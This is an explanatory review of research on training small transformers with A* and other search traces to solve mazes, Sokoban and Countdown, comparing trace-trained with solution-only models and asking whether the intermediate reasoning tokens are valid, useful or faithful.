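# Training transformers on search traces, and whether intermediate reasoning tokens carry meaning

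## Search, traces and four senses of "meaning"

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Several research groups have trained small transformers from scratch to solve puzzles such as mazes. The training data includes each puzzle, its answer, and a log of the steps a conventional search algorithm took to find that answer. A model trained this way writes its own log before giving its answer. On many puzzles, it is right more often than a model trained without the logs.

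Researchers disagree about what the log contributes, and the disagreement extends to reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before they answer. Everything a model writes between the problem and its final answer is called its intermediate tokens. In a reasoning model, these tokens form a reasoning trace, mostly in ordinary language, that reads like someone thinking aloud. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking such a trace is close to impossible. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the trace runs to dozens of pages, can be read in several ways, and results from training data that outsiders cannot inspect. Mazes avoid these difficulties because the rules are explicit, the researcher controls every training example, and a short program can test each step.

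### How a transformer writes, and what a plan is

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. An ordinary language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words and pieces of words, while the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues need only 944 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each item in the vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws the token that marks the end of the output. In training, the network processes complete example sequences, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next.

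This matters for hard problems because the model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it must answer immediately, it has very little computation to choose the first move of a route, even though the right move may depend on a dead end twenty cells away. Writing other tokens first gives it more passes, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

A planning problem has a start state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In a grid maze, the state is the traveller's current cell, and the actions are single steps up, down, left or right. A plan is correct if every step goes from a free cell to a neighbouring free cell and the last step ends on the goal. It is optimal if no correct plan is shorter. Plan accuracy is the share of test problems for which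 the model's plan is correct, whether or not it is optimal.

Language models do better on many tasks when they write intermediate steps first. Valmeekam and colleagues credit this observation to several papers, including Nye and colleagues' work on "scratchpads" in 2021 and Wei and colleagues' on chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Planning was an obvious next application because language models were bad at it. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that most training text records the outcome of a decision and leaves out the false starts. A model trained on it has seen few examples of anyone noticing a mistake and going back, so one early mistake leads to more. They therefore trained a model on the whole search, including the dead ends.

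In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did something similar with A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7 percent of unseen puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban. Their experiments compare a solution-only model, trained on problems followed directly by their answers, with a trace-trained model, whose training data also includes a search trace between each problem and its answer. Much of the later work repeats this comparison. A search trace is a log of the algorithm's steps, including those that led nowhere, written as a token sequence.

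### A* on a nine-cell maze

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* (pronounced "A-star") in 1968. The algorithm keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that the search has reached but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells it has finished with. For each cell n it stores g(n), the number of steps from the start to n along the best route so far, and h(n), an estimate of the number still to go. In these mazes the estimate is the Manhattan distance, which counts the columns and rows between the cell and the goal:

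h(n) = |x(n) − x(goal)| + |y(n) − y(goal)|

The sum f(n) = g(n) + h(n) estimates the length of a whole route through n. A* takes the cell with the lowest f from the open list and moves it to the closed list. If that cell is the goal, the search ends, and A* recovers the plan by stepping back from each cell to its parent, the cell from which the search reached it. Otherwise, it computes g and h for the free neighbouring cells and adds the new ones to the open list. If a neighbour is already on that list and the new route to it is shorter, A* lowers its g. A* then repeats these steps.

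The Manhattan distance ignores walls, so it can be too low but never too high. This is why A* finds a shortest route. When A* closes the goal, the goal's f is the length of the route it has found. Every cell still on the open list has an f at least as large, and because the distance estimate is never too high, no route through those cells can be shorter.

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their trace format with a 3-by-3 maze. Two coordinates, x then y, identify each cell; the start is 0 2 and the goal is 1 0. The program prints a line beginning with "create" when A* adds a cell to the open list, and one beginning with "close" when A* moves a cell to the closed list. Each line ends with two cost tokens, g then h, each prefixed with the letter c to distinguish it from a coordinate.

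| Line of the trace | g + h = f | What A* has done |
|---|---|---|
| `create 0 2 c0 c3` | 0 + 3 = 3 | Put the start on the open list; the goal is one column and two rows away |
| `close 0 2 c0 c3` | 0 + 3 = 3 | Taken the start, the only cell on the list |
| `create 0 1 c1 c2` | 1 + 2 = 3 | Added the start's one free neighbour |
| `close 0 1 c1 c2` | 1 + 2 = 3 | Taken that neighbour, again the only choice |
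| `create 0 0 c2 c1` | 2 + 1 = 3 | Added a cell two steps from the start |
| `create 1 1 c2 c1` | 2 + 1 = 3 | Added another cell at the same distance |
| `close 0 0 c2 c1` | 2 + 1 = 3 | Picked one of two cells with equal f |
| `create 1 0 c3 c0` | 3 + 0 = 3 | Reached the goal cell, three steps from the start |
| `close 1 0 c3 c0` | 3 + 0 = 3 | Closed the goal, which ends the search |

Four more lines, each beginning with "plan", then give the answer: 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0.

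Every f here is 3, so A* chose 0 0 over 1 1 by a tie-break. If it had closed 1 1 instead, it could have reached the goal from there and returned the plan 0 2, 0 1, 1 1, 1 0, which is just as short. One maze can therefore have several valid traces and several optimal plans. Lehnert and colleagues built one dataset with fixed tie-breaks, so that each problem has a single right trace, and another with random tie-breaks. The trace also carries information about the maze. Cell 1 2 must be a wall, because it lies beside the start and A* never created a node for it.

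A program can check such a trace by replaying it line by line with its own open and closed lists. At a "create" line it tests whether the cell is free and next to the last closed cell. At a "close" line it tests whether the cell is on the open list. By the end, the trace must have closed the goal, and the plan must match the route that the parents give. If the seventh line were `close 2 1 c3 c2`, the check would fail there, because no earlier line had put 2 1 on the open list. A stricter program could also recompute both costs and confirm that each closed cell had the lowest f available. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker of this general kind, but their list of errors includes neither a wrong cost nor closing a cell whose f was not the lowest. What a report of trace validity means therefore depends on which rules the program enforced.

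The example's nine lines total 45 tokens, but a trace for the 30 by 30 mazes in the experiments can contain thousands. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (*Dualformer*, 2024) and Valmeekam and colleagues kept the same line format, which makes the maze studies easier to compare.

### Sokoban, Countdown and unfamiliar problems

In Sokoban a worker moves around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a dock. The worker can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Lehnert and colleagues compute the heuristic h by matching each box to its closest dock and adding up the Manhattan distances.

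Sokoban is harder than a maze because each state includes the positions of the worker and all the boxes. The levels in Lehnert and colleagues' dataset are 7 by 7 cells, with a wall around the edge, two more wall cells inside and two boxes. That leaves 23 free cells. A maze of the same shape would have 23 states, one for each cell, while the Sokoban level has up to 5,313. The traces are therefore longer, with some reaching almost 100,000 tokens, and the researchers kept only sequences of up to 10,000.

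Countdown is a number game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. Gandhi and colleagues use four inputs and targets from 10 to 100. In one of their examples, the inputs are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. The direct solution takes three operations: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. A search trace for the same problem goes through thirty intermediate positions before reaching 18 by a different route. Four inputs give six possible pairs, and with four operations there are 24 possible first moves, most of which don't lead to the target.

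How well a model does on new problems depends on how much they differ from the ones it trained on. A test is in distribution if its problems are new to the model but come from the same source as the training problems, and out of distribution if they differ in kind, size or difficulty. Gandhi and colleagues held back a tenth of the Countdown targets, so at test time the model has to reach numbers that were never targets in training.

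Valmeekam and colleagues generate mazes in different ways. Wilson's algorithm carves passages without loops, so exactly one route joins any two cells. The "drunkard's walk" digs out cells along a random path, which leaves cave-like open chambers and looping corridors. Lehnert and colleagues' generator turns a random 30 to 50 percent of the cells into walls. The last two kinds of maze are out of distribution for a model trained on Wilson mazes, but A* solves all three without any change. A network that had learned A* should be able to apply it to the cave-like mazes. Failure on them is evidence that the network didn't learn the algorithm, though it doesn't prove that the network learned no part of it.

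### Four questions about a trace

When people call a trace meaningful, they may be claiming that it is valid, that it helps, that the model uses what is in it, or that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Some of these claims can be true of a trace when others are false.

A trace's validity depends only on its text. If we change `create 1 1 c2 c1` to `create 1 2 c2 c2` in the nine-line trace, the search enters a wall and the trace fails the check, but the plan below it is still perfect. Valmeekam and colleagues found right plans after invalid traces in their models' output, as well as wrong plans after valid traces.

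Comparing models trained with and without traces shows whether traces help, and they can help a great deal without being valid. In the same experiments, a model trained only on solutions solved 10.0 percent of new Wilson mazes. A model trained on swapped traces, where each maze kept its own correct plan but was paired with the trace of a different maze, solved 83.3 percent. None of the traces it wrote before those correct plans was valid.

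Traces can also be valid and add almost nothing to accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model that already had general training, on correct traces. It solved 100.0 percent of Wilson mazes, with a valid trace every time, but the version trained on answers alone already solved 99.7 percent, which left little room for improvement. On mazes with longer corridors, outside the training distribution, correct traces raised the model's accuracy from 78.2 to 99.3 percent.

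Testing whether the answer depends on the content of the trace requires changing that content and seeing whether the answer changes. An experimenter could stop a model at the end of the nine lines, rewrite them so that the search goes through 1 1 instead of 0 0, and let the model continue with the plan. If the plan then runs through 1 1, the model is using its trace. If it still runs through 0 0, the model is probably getting the route from the maze.

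Mismatches between trace and plan that occur without tampering give a partial answer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct Wilson traces, and 8.24 percent of the traces it produced followed the search rules but led to a different plan from the one the model gave. The model cannot simply have copied its plan from those traces. A match is weaker evidence that the model used the trace, because it might work out the trace and the plan separately from the same maze. A model could also use an invalid trace, for example by reading its plan off the parents in a trace whose h values are all wrong.

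A trace is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Neither a trace checker nor an accuracy score tests this, because the computation happens in the network's internal numbers, so the example here is hypothetical. A network's layers might find the route by eliminating dead ends until one corridor remains, a sound method unrelated to A*. Because it was trained on A* traces, the network might still write a valid A* trace before giving the plan. That trace would be unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the network found the route.

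Suppose further that the network takes the length of its plan from the last "c3" in the trace. Changing that token would then change the answer, so the network uses the trace, and the trace may well raise accuracy. But the trace would still misdescribe how the network found the route. Conversely, a trace can be invalid but faithful if the network runs something like A* internally, passes through a wall by mistake, and the trace contains the same mistake.

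## Training on correct search traces

In the Searchformer experiments, Lehnert and colleagues used encoder-decoder transformers, in which the encoder processes the problem and the decoder generates the output token by token. The maze models have 15, 46 or 175 million parameters. The Sokoban experiments also used a larger model, which the paper lists at 757 million parameters in one place and 747 million in another.

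### Mazes of up to 900 cells

Maze datasets with fixed tie-breaks are scored differently from those with random tie-breaks. With fixed tie-breaks, a model passes only if it reproduces the one correct output. A trace-trained model's output includes the trace, so it fails the maze if even one cost token among thousands is wrong. With random tie-breaks, Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 outputs for each maze and counted a success if any of them contained an optimal plan, regardless of the trace.

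Traces helped under both rules. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) lists exact-match scores for the models that Lehnert and colleagues trained on 100,000 mazes. On 30 by 30 mazes, the 175-million-parameter solution-only model scored 19.3 percent, and the trace-trained model of the same size scored 70.2 percent. On 10 by 10 mazes, they scored almost the same, at 94.9 and 98.5 percent. Su and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15-million-parameter models and 64 attempts per maze. The solution-only model found an optimal plan for 30.0 percent of 30 by 30 mazes, and the trace-trained model found one for 93.3 percent.

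Training on traces helped most when data was scarce. With 100,000 examples or fewer, the solution-only models' accuracy fell sharply, while the trace-trained models stayed fairly accurate. A solution-only model matched the weakest trace-trained one only when its training set was much larger, and adding parameters helped little.

Lehnert and colleagues were surprised that such long outputs worked at all. If a model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each token wrong, an output of 2,000 tokens would be flawless only about 14 percent of the time. In their tests on the data with fixed tie-breaks, trace-trained models wrote outputs thousands of tokens long without error for more than 90 percent of mazes. At 2,000 tokens, a 90 percent success rate requires a per-token error rate of about one in 19,000. An exact match also guarantees that the trace is valid, which scoring by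 the best of 64 does not, because it ignores the trace.

### Sokoban

Lehnert and colleagues repeated the experiment on 200 unseen Sokoban levels, using random tie-breaks and 64 attempts per level. The table counts a level as solved if at least one attempt got every box onto a dock.

| Parameters | Training | Solved (%) | Solved optimally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solutions only | 90.3 | 86.8 |
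| 45 million | A* traces | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| 45 million | A* traces, then three rounds of shortening | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 175 million | Solutions only | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| 175 million | A* traces | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| 757 million | Solutions only | 96.5 | 92.2 |

Traces help far less here than on large mazes, where the gap was fifty points. They add 4.0 points to the share of levels solved optimally at 45 million parameters, and 3.2 points at 175 million. If any correct plan counts, the 175-million-parameter solution-only model is half a point ahead. On optimal plans, the largest solution-only model is one point behind the 175-million-parameter trace-trained model, a difference of two levels out of 200 that is within the standard errors. A solution-only model already finds an optimal plan for nearly nine levels in ten, which leaves little room for improvement. The 10,000-token limit on training sequences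 may also matter, because it removed the levels on which A* had searched longest.

### Making the traces shorter

The name Searchformer strictly belongs to the models that come out of a further procedure, which Lehnert and colleagues call search dynamics bootstrapping. It starts from the 45-million-parameter model trained on A* traces with random tie-breaks. The randomness is essential, because a model that always wrote the same trace for a puzzle would leave nothing to choose from. One round goes as follows:

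1. For each training puzzle, sample 32 outputs, each consisting of a trace and a plan.
2. Discard every output whose plan is not optimal.
3. If the shortest remaining output is shorter than the puzzle's original training sequence, put it in a new dataset. Otherwise put the original sequence there.
4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the new dataset.

The next round starts from the retrained model. Nearly all the accuracy gain came in the first round, which raised the share of optimally solved levels from 90.8 to 93.5 percent. The second and third rounds mostly shortened the traces. By the end, the traces were on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A* on levels Searchformer solved optimally.

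Lehnert and colleagues describe this as 26.8 percent fewer search steps and conclude that Searchformer no longer imitates A* but has found a more efficient way to search. The claim that it no longer imitates A* follows from the training procedure. After the first round, the model learns from its own outputs, and the filter tests only whether the plan is optimal and the sequence is short.

The second half is less certain, because they measured tokens. A trace can become shorter because the model makes better choices about which state to explore next, including luckier choices among ties. It can also become shorter because the model leaves out lines that a real search would need, and the filter would select for that equally. Su and colleagues remark that Searchformer's shorter traces sketch the search process. They also averaged trace length over all 64 outputs for each test level, not only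 those with optimal plans. The model trained on full traces averaged 3,600 tokens and Searchformer, after three rounds, averaged 3,283, only about 9 percent fewer.

### Leaving parts of the trace out

If a model can omit steps and still find the plan, a researcher can try removing them from the training data directly. Su and colleagues did this with Dualformer, which uses the same architecture and puzzles as Searchformer and 100,000 training examples. They defined four levels of deletion, each of which includes the one before. Applied to the nine-line trace of the 3 by 3 maze, they work like this:

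| Level | What the software deletes | What remains of the 45 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All "close" lines | 5 lines, 25 tokens |
| 2 | The cost tokens as well | 5 lines, 15 tokens |
| 3 | A random 30 percent of the "create" lines as well | Usually 3 or 4 lines of 3 tokens |
| 4 | The whole trace | Nothing; the plan follows the problem directly |

The software randomly picks a deletion level each time it uses a training example, so the model trains on the same maze with different parts of its trace missing. For mazes, it keeps the full trace 45 percent of the time, applies each of the first three levels one time in six, and deletes the entire trace 5 percent of the time.

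The user can then choose whether a Dualformer writes a trace by supplying the first token of its output. After "create", the model writes a trace and then a plan, and after "plan", it writes the plan immediately. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which at least one of 64 attempts was optimal.

| Maze | Solution-only | Full A* traces | Dualformer, plan only | Dualformer, trace and plan |
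|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | 72.0 | 94.6 | 91.8 | 99.6 |
| 20 by 20 | 56.3 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 98.9 |
| 30 by 30 | 30.0 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 97.6 |

(The published figures for 25 by 25 mazes are missing here because they include more optimally solved mazes than solved ones, which is impossible. The Sokoban figures for plan-only mode have the same fault.)

Training on incomplete traces therefore worked at least as well as training on complete ones, and it shortened the output. On 30 by 30 mazes, Dualformer's traces averaged 854 tokens, compared with 1,538 for the model trained on full traces. Su and colleagues also trained models on full traces mixed with bare solutions in several proportions, and Dualformer found optimal plans more often than all of them in both modes. When they supplied no first token, leaving the model to generate a trace or not, the share of correct plans that came with a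 trace rose with maze size and wall density.

Unlike A*, Dualformer also became unreliable when the density of walls differed from its training data. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20 by 20 mazes in which walls filled 30 to 50 percent of the cells, then tested it on 50 mazes at each of several densities. It found optimal plans for 97 to 100 percent of mazes within the training range, but only 68 percent at 60 percent walls. At 10 and 20 percent walls, it solved none, even with 64 attempts at each maze. Su and colleagues guess that the problem description, which lists the walls, had become shorter than any in training. On rectangular mazes with one side shortened, the same model still scored between 73 and 100 percent.

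A similar technique gave small gains on mathematics questions written in ordinary language. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on worked solutions and deleted each step with a probability of 10 percent. When the model gave one answer per question, its accuracy rose from 16.9 to 18.6 percent.

### Learning from searches that fail

All the A* traces so far come from an algorithm that always finds a shortest route. Gandhi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can learn from much worse searches. Their Countdown data comes from twelve strategies built on depth-first and breadth-first search. Depth-first search follows one sequence of moves to its end before trying another. Breadth-first search advances several sequences together, and here it kept only the best one to five at each stage. One of two rough rules guided each search. The first used the gap between the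 target and the sum of the remaining numbers, and the second used the gap between that sum and a factor of the target. Combining the two rules with the five limits on sequences kept gives ten breadth-first strategies, and using each rule with depth-first search gives the other two.

These strategies reached the target in only about 285,000 (57 percent) of the 500,000 training traces, and the rest recorded failed searches. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model with 250 million parameters on these traces and another on 500,000 correct, direct solutions to the same problems, for the same number of training steps. On new sets of inputs, the trace-trained model solved 51.3 percent of problems, while the other solved 25.7 percent. The trace-trained model did better even though its training data contained fewer correct answers and it made about two arithmetic mistakes per trace.

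The model didn't closely copy any one of the twelve search strategies it was trained on. Its searches overlapped most with depth-first search guided by the sum rule, scoring 0.57 on a measure of shared states where 1 means that two searches visited exactly the same states. Its accuracy was slightly below the average of the twelve strategies.

Further training took the model past that average. Gandhi and colleagues sampled outputs from the model, trained it on 100,000 correct ones and repeated the cycle three times, which added about 5 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short traces added about 6. The improved models solved about 36 percent of the training problems on which the original search had failed, but each of those problems had been given to only one of twelve strategies, and another might have solved it. The models solved about 4 percent of the problems that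 none of the twelve strategies could solve.

*Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) made more use of the correct solutions. A model trained on search traces completed 73 percent of problems when given the first of the three correct operations as a hint, and 92 percent when given the first two. But outputs that begin with such hints are very different from what the model would write unaided, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on them would damage its ability to search. So they put the hints inside the model's own failed searches. Their software finds a point where the search was on the correct path but went on to explore a wrong state, replaces that state with the right one, and deletes everything after it. The model continues from there, and if it fails again, the software inserts the next correct state in the same way.

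After training on the successful results and then reinforcement learning, the model solved 74.8 percent of problems with familiar targets and 73.3 percent of those with new ones. Without the edited traces, the same reinforcement learning gave 65.1 and 65.9 percent. The edited traces contain the right state only because the researchers already had the answer, so no search algorithm would have produced them. They were still better training material than traces that came entirely from the model.

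### Spending the same computation on more guesses

A Countdown search trace can run to 4,096 tokens, so comparing one trace with one direct solution gives the trace-trained model far more computation per problem. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, evened this out by letting the solution-only model guess repeatedly. They counted a problem as solved if any guess was right, and compared the models at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. For N outputs of T tokens each, they estimate the cost as

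N × L × [a × T + d × T(T + 1)/2]

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and a is a constant for the work that each token needs on its own. The second term arises because every new token has to take account of all the earlier ones, and it makes long outputs disproportionately expensive. For their Countdown model with 17 million parameters, one trace of 4,096 tokens costs about 43 percent more than sixteen answers of 256 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same.

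The solution-only model outperformed the trace-trained model on Countdown at every budget, but the trace-trained model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

Qin and colleagues found two faults in the Countdown traces. First, the traces taught a mediocre strategy. The depth-first search that produced them solves 57 percent of problems, and the trace-trained model failed on much the same problems. Enlarging the trace-trained model from 3 to 144 million parameters brought no improvement. The solution-only model did improve with size, and it needed fewer than ten guesses for most of the problems it could solve. Second, the traces spelled out steps the network could do internally. When Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each line of search from the training data, the trace-trained model solved 124 of 200 test problems at the largest budget,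 up from 102, and its accuracy became comparable to that of the solution-only model.

They attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to the number of consecutive choices that must be right. For example, if a model gets each of three choices right half the time, one guess in eight is correct, so a handful of guesses will probably be enough. With fifty choices, only about one guess in 200 is correct even if the model gets each choice right 90 percent of the time. A model that can backtrack may repair a single bad choice without starting again.

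To test the explanation, Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown problems together, and the solution-only model's lead shrank or reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This narrowed the trace-trained model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were inconclusive.

Repeated guessing requires a way to recognise the right guess. A short program can check guesses for Countdown and Sudoku. When Qin and colleagues chose the most frequent answer instead, the solution-only model did little better on Countdown than with a single guess.

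Reinforcement learning reversed part of this result. Qin and colleagues trained the Countdown models further, rewarding correct answers regardless of what the trace contained. The trace-trained model then solved nearly 70 percent of test problems at the largest budget, compared with 57 percent for the search it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like that search's. The solution-only model now solved 82 of 200 problems on its first guess, but it could already solve all 82 within 64 guesses before reinforcement learning. Its guesses had also become so similar that further ones added little. These results suggest that traces from a poor search hurt a model that can only imitate them, but allow it to improve more through reinforcement learning.

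### Changing the training objective

Nolte and colleagues questioned the solution-only baseline from another direction. The usual training objective, next-token prediction, minimises

−Σ log P(next token | all tokens so far)

over the sequence, and during training the tokens so far are always the correct ones. Most of a maze route is then easy to predict. Once the model has been shown the first cells of the right corridor, the next cell is usually just the next one along. The hard decision, which corridor to enter, makes up a small part of the total, and the network can get most tokens right with a rule that is useless for planning. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had described this shortcut earlier in 2024, and called it the Clever Hans cheat.

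Nolte and colleagues kept the bare solutions and changed the objective. Their method, MLM-U, hides a random selection of tokens and trains the network to predict them from the rest, so that it minimises

−E log P(hidden tokens | visible tokens)

where E is the average over random selections. The hidden share varies uniformly between nothing and everything (the U stands for uniform). On the 3 by 3 maze, one training step might hide the middle two cells of the route 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0, and another might hide all but the last. The model therefore has to predict several steps ahead and also backwards from the goal. At test time it writes its plan from left to right, like the others. The table gives exact-match accuracy on mazes from Lehnert and colleagues' dataset with fixed tie-breaks.

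| Objective and data | Parameters | 10 by 10 | 20 by 20 | 30 by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, solutions only | 15 million | 93.6 | 39.0 | 13.3 |
| Next token, solutions only | 175 million | 94.9 | 53.5 | 19.3 |
| Next token, A* traces | 175 million | 98.5 | 90.4 | 70.2 |
| MLM-U, solutions only | 8 million | 98.5 | 95.2 | 85.5 |

A model trained without traces and with less than a twentieth of the parameters beat the best trace-trained model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Nolte and colleagues copied the first three rows from the Searchformer experiments. Those experiments used exact matching, which counts an output as wrong if there is an error anywhere in the trace, so 70.2 percent probably understates how often the plan was right. The amount of training also differed, since by the published settings Lehnert and colleagues' models went through 100,000 mazes 64 times,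 while Nolte and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 passes.

Neither objection applies to a second experiment, in which Nolte and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves, with 8 million parameters each and the same limit on passes. They chose the network design that suited next-token prediction better. The mazes had only one direct route from start to goal. On 30 by 30 mazes, next-token prediction reached 18.8 percent and MLM-U reached 93.8 percent. A transformer can thus learn to solve large mazes from solutions alone, and the solution-only models' failure on them is at least partly due to the training objective.

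### Teaching a model to back out of a dead end

More recent work has trained existing language models to recover from mistakes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model on correct solutions, then have it continue from partial solutions while a program checks each step. When a branch fails, the software turns it into a training example whose correct response is a "backtrack" action naming the last good step. At test time, other software carries out that action by deleting the failed branch from the model's input, and in many of the experiments it leaves a short note on what went wrong.

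The largest gain came on a route-finding task in which the model is shown only the exits from its current position, so it can't recognise a dead end before reaching it. Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, reached the goal in 3.8 percent of cases after training on correct routes, and in 76.5 percent after training on failed branches too. Wrong guesses are unavoidable in this task, and a model trained only on correct routes has had no examples of how to recover from them. The result shows that recovery has to be taught, but not how much it matters when the whole problem is visible from the start.

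The other tasks are closer to that case. The method raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, from 65 to 82 percent on 4 by 4 Sudoku of mixed difficulty. In Blocksworld, a planning problem about restacking lettered blocks, accuracy rose from 29.4 to 50.4 percent.

Recovery accounts for only part of this. Across three runs, nearly 700 Blocksworld problems were solvable only with the new method, and Beresnev and colleagues credit backtracking with helping on just over 11 percent of them. For Sudoku, they also trained a fresh copy of the model once on all the data the process had collected, including failed branches. It reached 69 or 74 percent, depending on how the software had explored, so the repeated cycle of training and exploring also contributed a good deal. Extra training on failed branches made the model's backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles it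 solved.

### Explanations that the comparison leaves open

A trace-trained model differs from a solution-only model in several ways. It makes hundreds or thousands of extra forward passes before it chooses the first move, and it can use what it has already written about the maze. It also gets more feedback in training, because it has to predict every line of the search as well as every cell of the route. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the gain to computation on demand and to a grounded chain of reasoning that leads to the plan. That may be right, but an experiment that adds the whole trace at once can only show that traces help, not which of these differences is responsible.

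Dualformer's plan-only mode separates some of the possible explanations for why training on traces helps. In this mode, the model has written no trace when it chooses its first move, so it has neither the extra passes nor any written steps to consult. It still found optimal plans for 80.0 percent of 30 by 30 mazes, compared with 30.0 percent for the solution-only model and 93.3 percent for the model that wrote full traces. On these mazes, much of the benefit therefore comes from how learning to predict traces changes the network's parameters. The success of MLM-U without any traces is consistent with this explanation.

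The content of the traces could still be essential during training. Even when parts were missing, Dualformer's training traces always came from a search of the maze being solved. Testing whether that connection matters requires traces with the usual length and format but no relation to the problem, such as Valmeekam and colleagues' swapped traces.

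## Whether maze models follow the algorithm they were taught

A model trained on A* traces writes text that resembles an A* search, often followed by a correct route. Lehnert and colleagues scored only the route in their tests with random tie-breaks. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program to check the search as well, and concluded that the validity of a trace is only loosely related to whether the route is correct. Their results support this conclusion for some mazes and contradict it for others.

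### Two training sets and five kinds of maze

The researchers used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, but started its parameters from random values instead of the pretrained ones. The small maze vocabulary reduced the parameter count from about 500 million to 380 million. Unlike Searchformer, this network has no separate encoder and processes the maze description, the trace and the plan as one sequence of up to 32,000 tokens. Training took 255,000 steps of eight examples each, or about four passes through 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

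The Wilson model was trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, and the Searchformer-style model was trained on mazes from Lehnert and colleagues' generator. Each model then attempted 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators.

Three of the generators produce tree-like mazes, which have no loops:

- Wilson's algorithm starts a random walk from an unvisited cell, continues until the walk hits the maze built so far, erases any loops in the walk and adds the rest. Every possible loop-free maze is equally likely.
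- Kruskal's algorithm removes walls at random, but only between regions that are still separate. Its mazes tend to have short connections and many dead ends.
- Randomised depth-first search (DFS) digs forward until it is stuck, then backs up to a cell from which it can dig again. This gives long corridors with few branches.

The other two, the drunkard's walk and the Searchformer-style generator, produce open mazes, in which routes can split and rejoin.

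In open mazes, A* has to check whether a neighbouring cell is already on the open list, a check that tree-like mazes never require. *Performative Thinking?*, a companion study by Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), includes the trace for an empty grid with its start at 18 11 and its goal at 15 12. When A* closes 17 11, it creates the neighbouring cell 17 12. It then closes 18 12, which is also next to 17 12, but it doesn't create 17 12 again because that cell is already on the open list.

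In a tree-like maze this situation can't arise, because the only neighbour the search has already met is the parent, the cell it came from. A model could therefore write all 500,000 traces in the Wilson training set with a simpler rule, "create each free neighbour except the parent". Unlike A*, this rule doesn't cover loops, but a network trained only on Wilson mazes has had no chance to learn how to handle them. Its failure on open mazes is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that it didn't learn a search procedure.

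### What the checker tests

The checker replays each trace and records only the first error, because one mistake can make many later lines illegal. The table shows the results for all 5,000 test mazes, as percentages of each model's responses.

| First error | What went wrong | Wilson model | Searchformer-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line is malformed | 35.76 | 31.12 |
| Not in open list | The trace closes a cell that isn't on the open list | 10.24 | 18.00 |
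| Trace-plan mismatch | The search is legal, but the plan is not the route it found | 8.24 | 6.72 |
| Wall exploration | The search enters a wall | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends without closing the goal | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Already closed | The trace closes the same cell twice | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Invalid neighbour | The trace creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one | 0.00 | 0.08 |
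| None | | 42.60 | 39.72 |

The models learned almost perfectly the local rule of moving only between adjacent cells. In 5,000 attempts, a jump to a non-adjacent cell was never the Wilson model's first error, and it was the Searchformer-style model's first error only four times. Both models were much worse at keeping track of the open list, which can depend on a line written thousands of tokens earlier.

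Parsing errors are the largest group, but they are hard to interpret because the checker tests for them first and stops when it finds one. A single missing token in an otherwise perfect search counts as a parsing error, as does complete gibberish, so the 35.76 percent mixes minor formatting mistakes with searches that went badly wrong.

The definition of validity also changed between versions of the paper. The first version counted closing a cell as a mistake if another cell on the open list had a lower f, but the later version does not. The later validity figures therefore measure how often a model wrote a legal search, and the share of traces that followed A* exactly could be lower.

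### How often trace and plan are both right

On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson model produced a correct plan 79.9 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of those plans followed a valid trace. On its own kind of maze, the Searchformer-style model produced a correct plan 56.2 percent of the time, and 81.1 percent of those plans followed a valid trace. Per 1,000 mazes, about 18 of the Wilson model's correct plans followed an invalid trace, compared with about 106 of the Searchformer-style model's.

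Neither result suggests a loose connection between valid traces and correct solutions. When the Wilson model solves a familiar maze, its trace is invalid about one time in 43.

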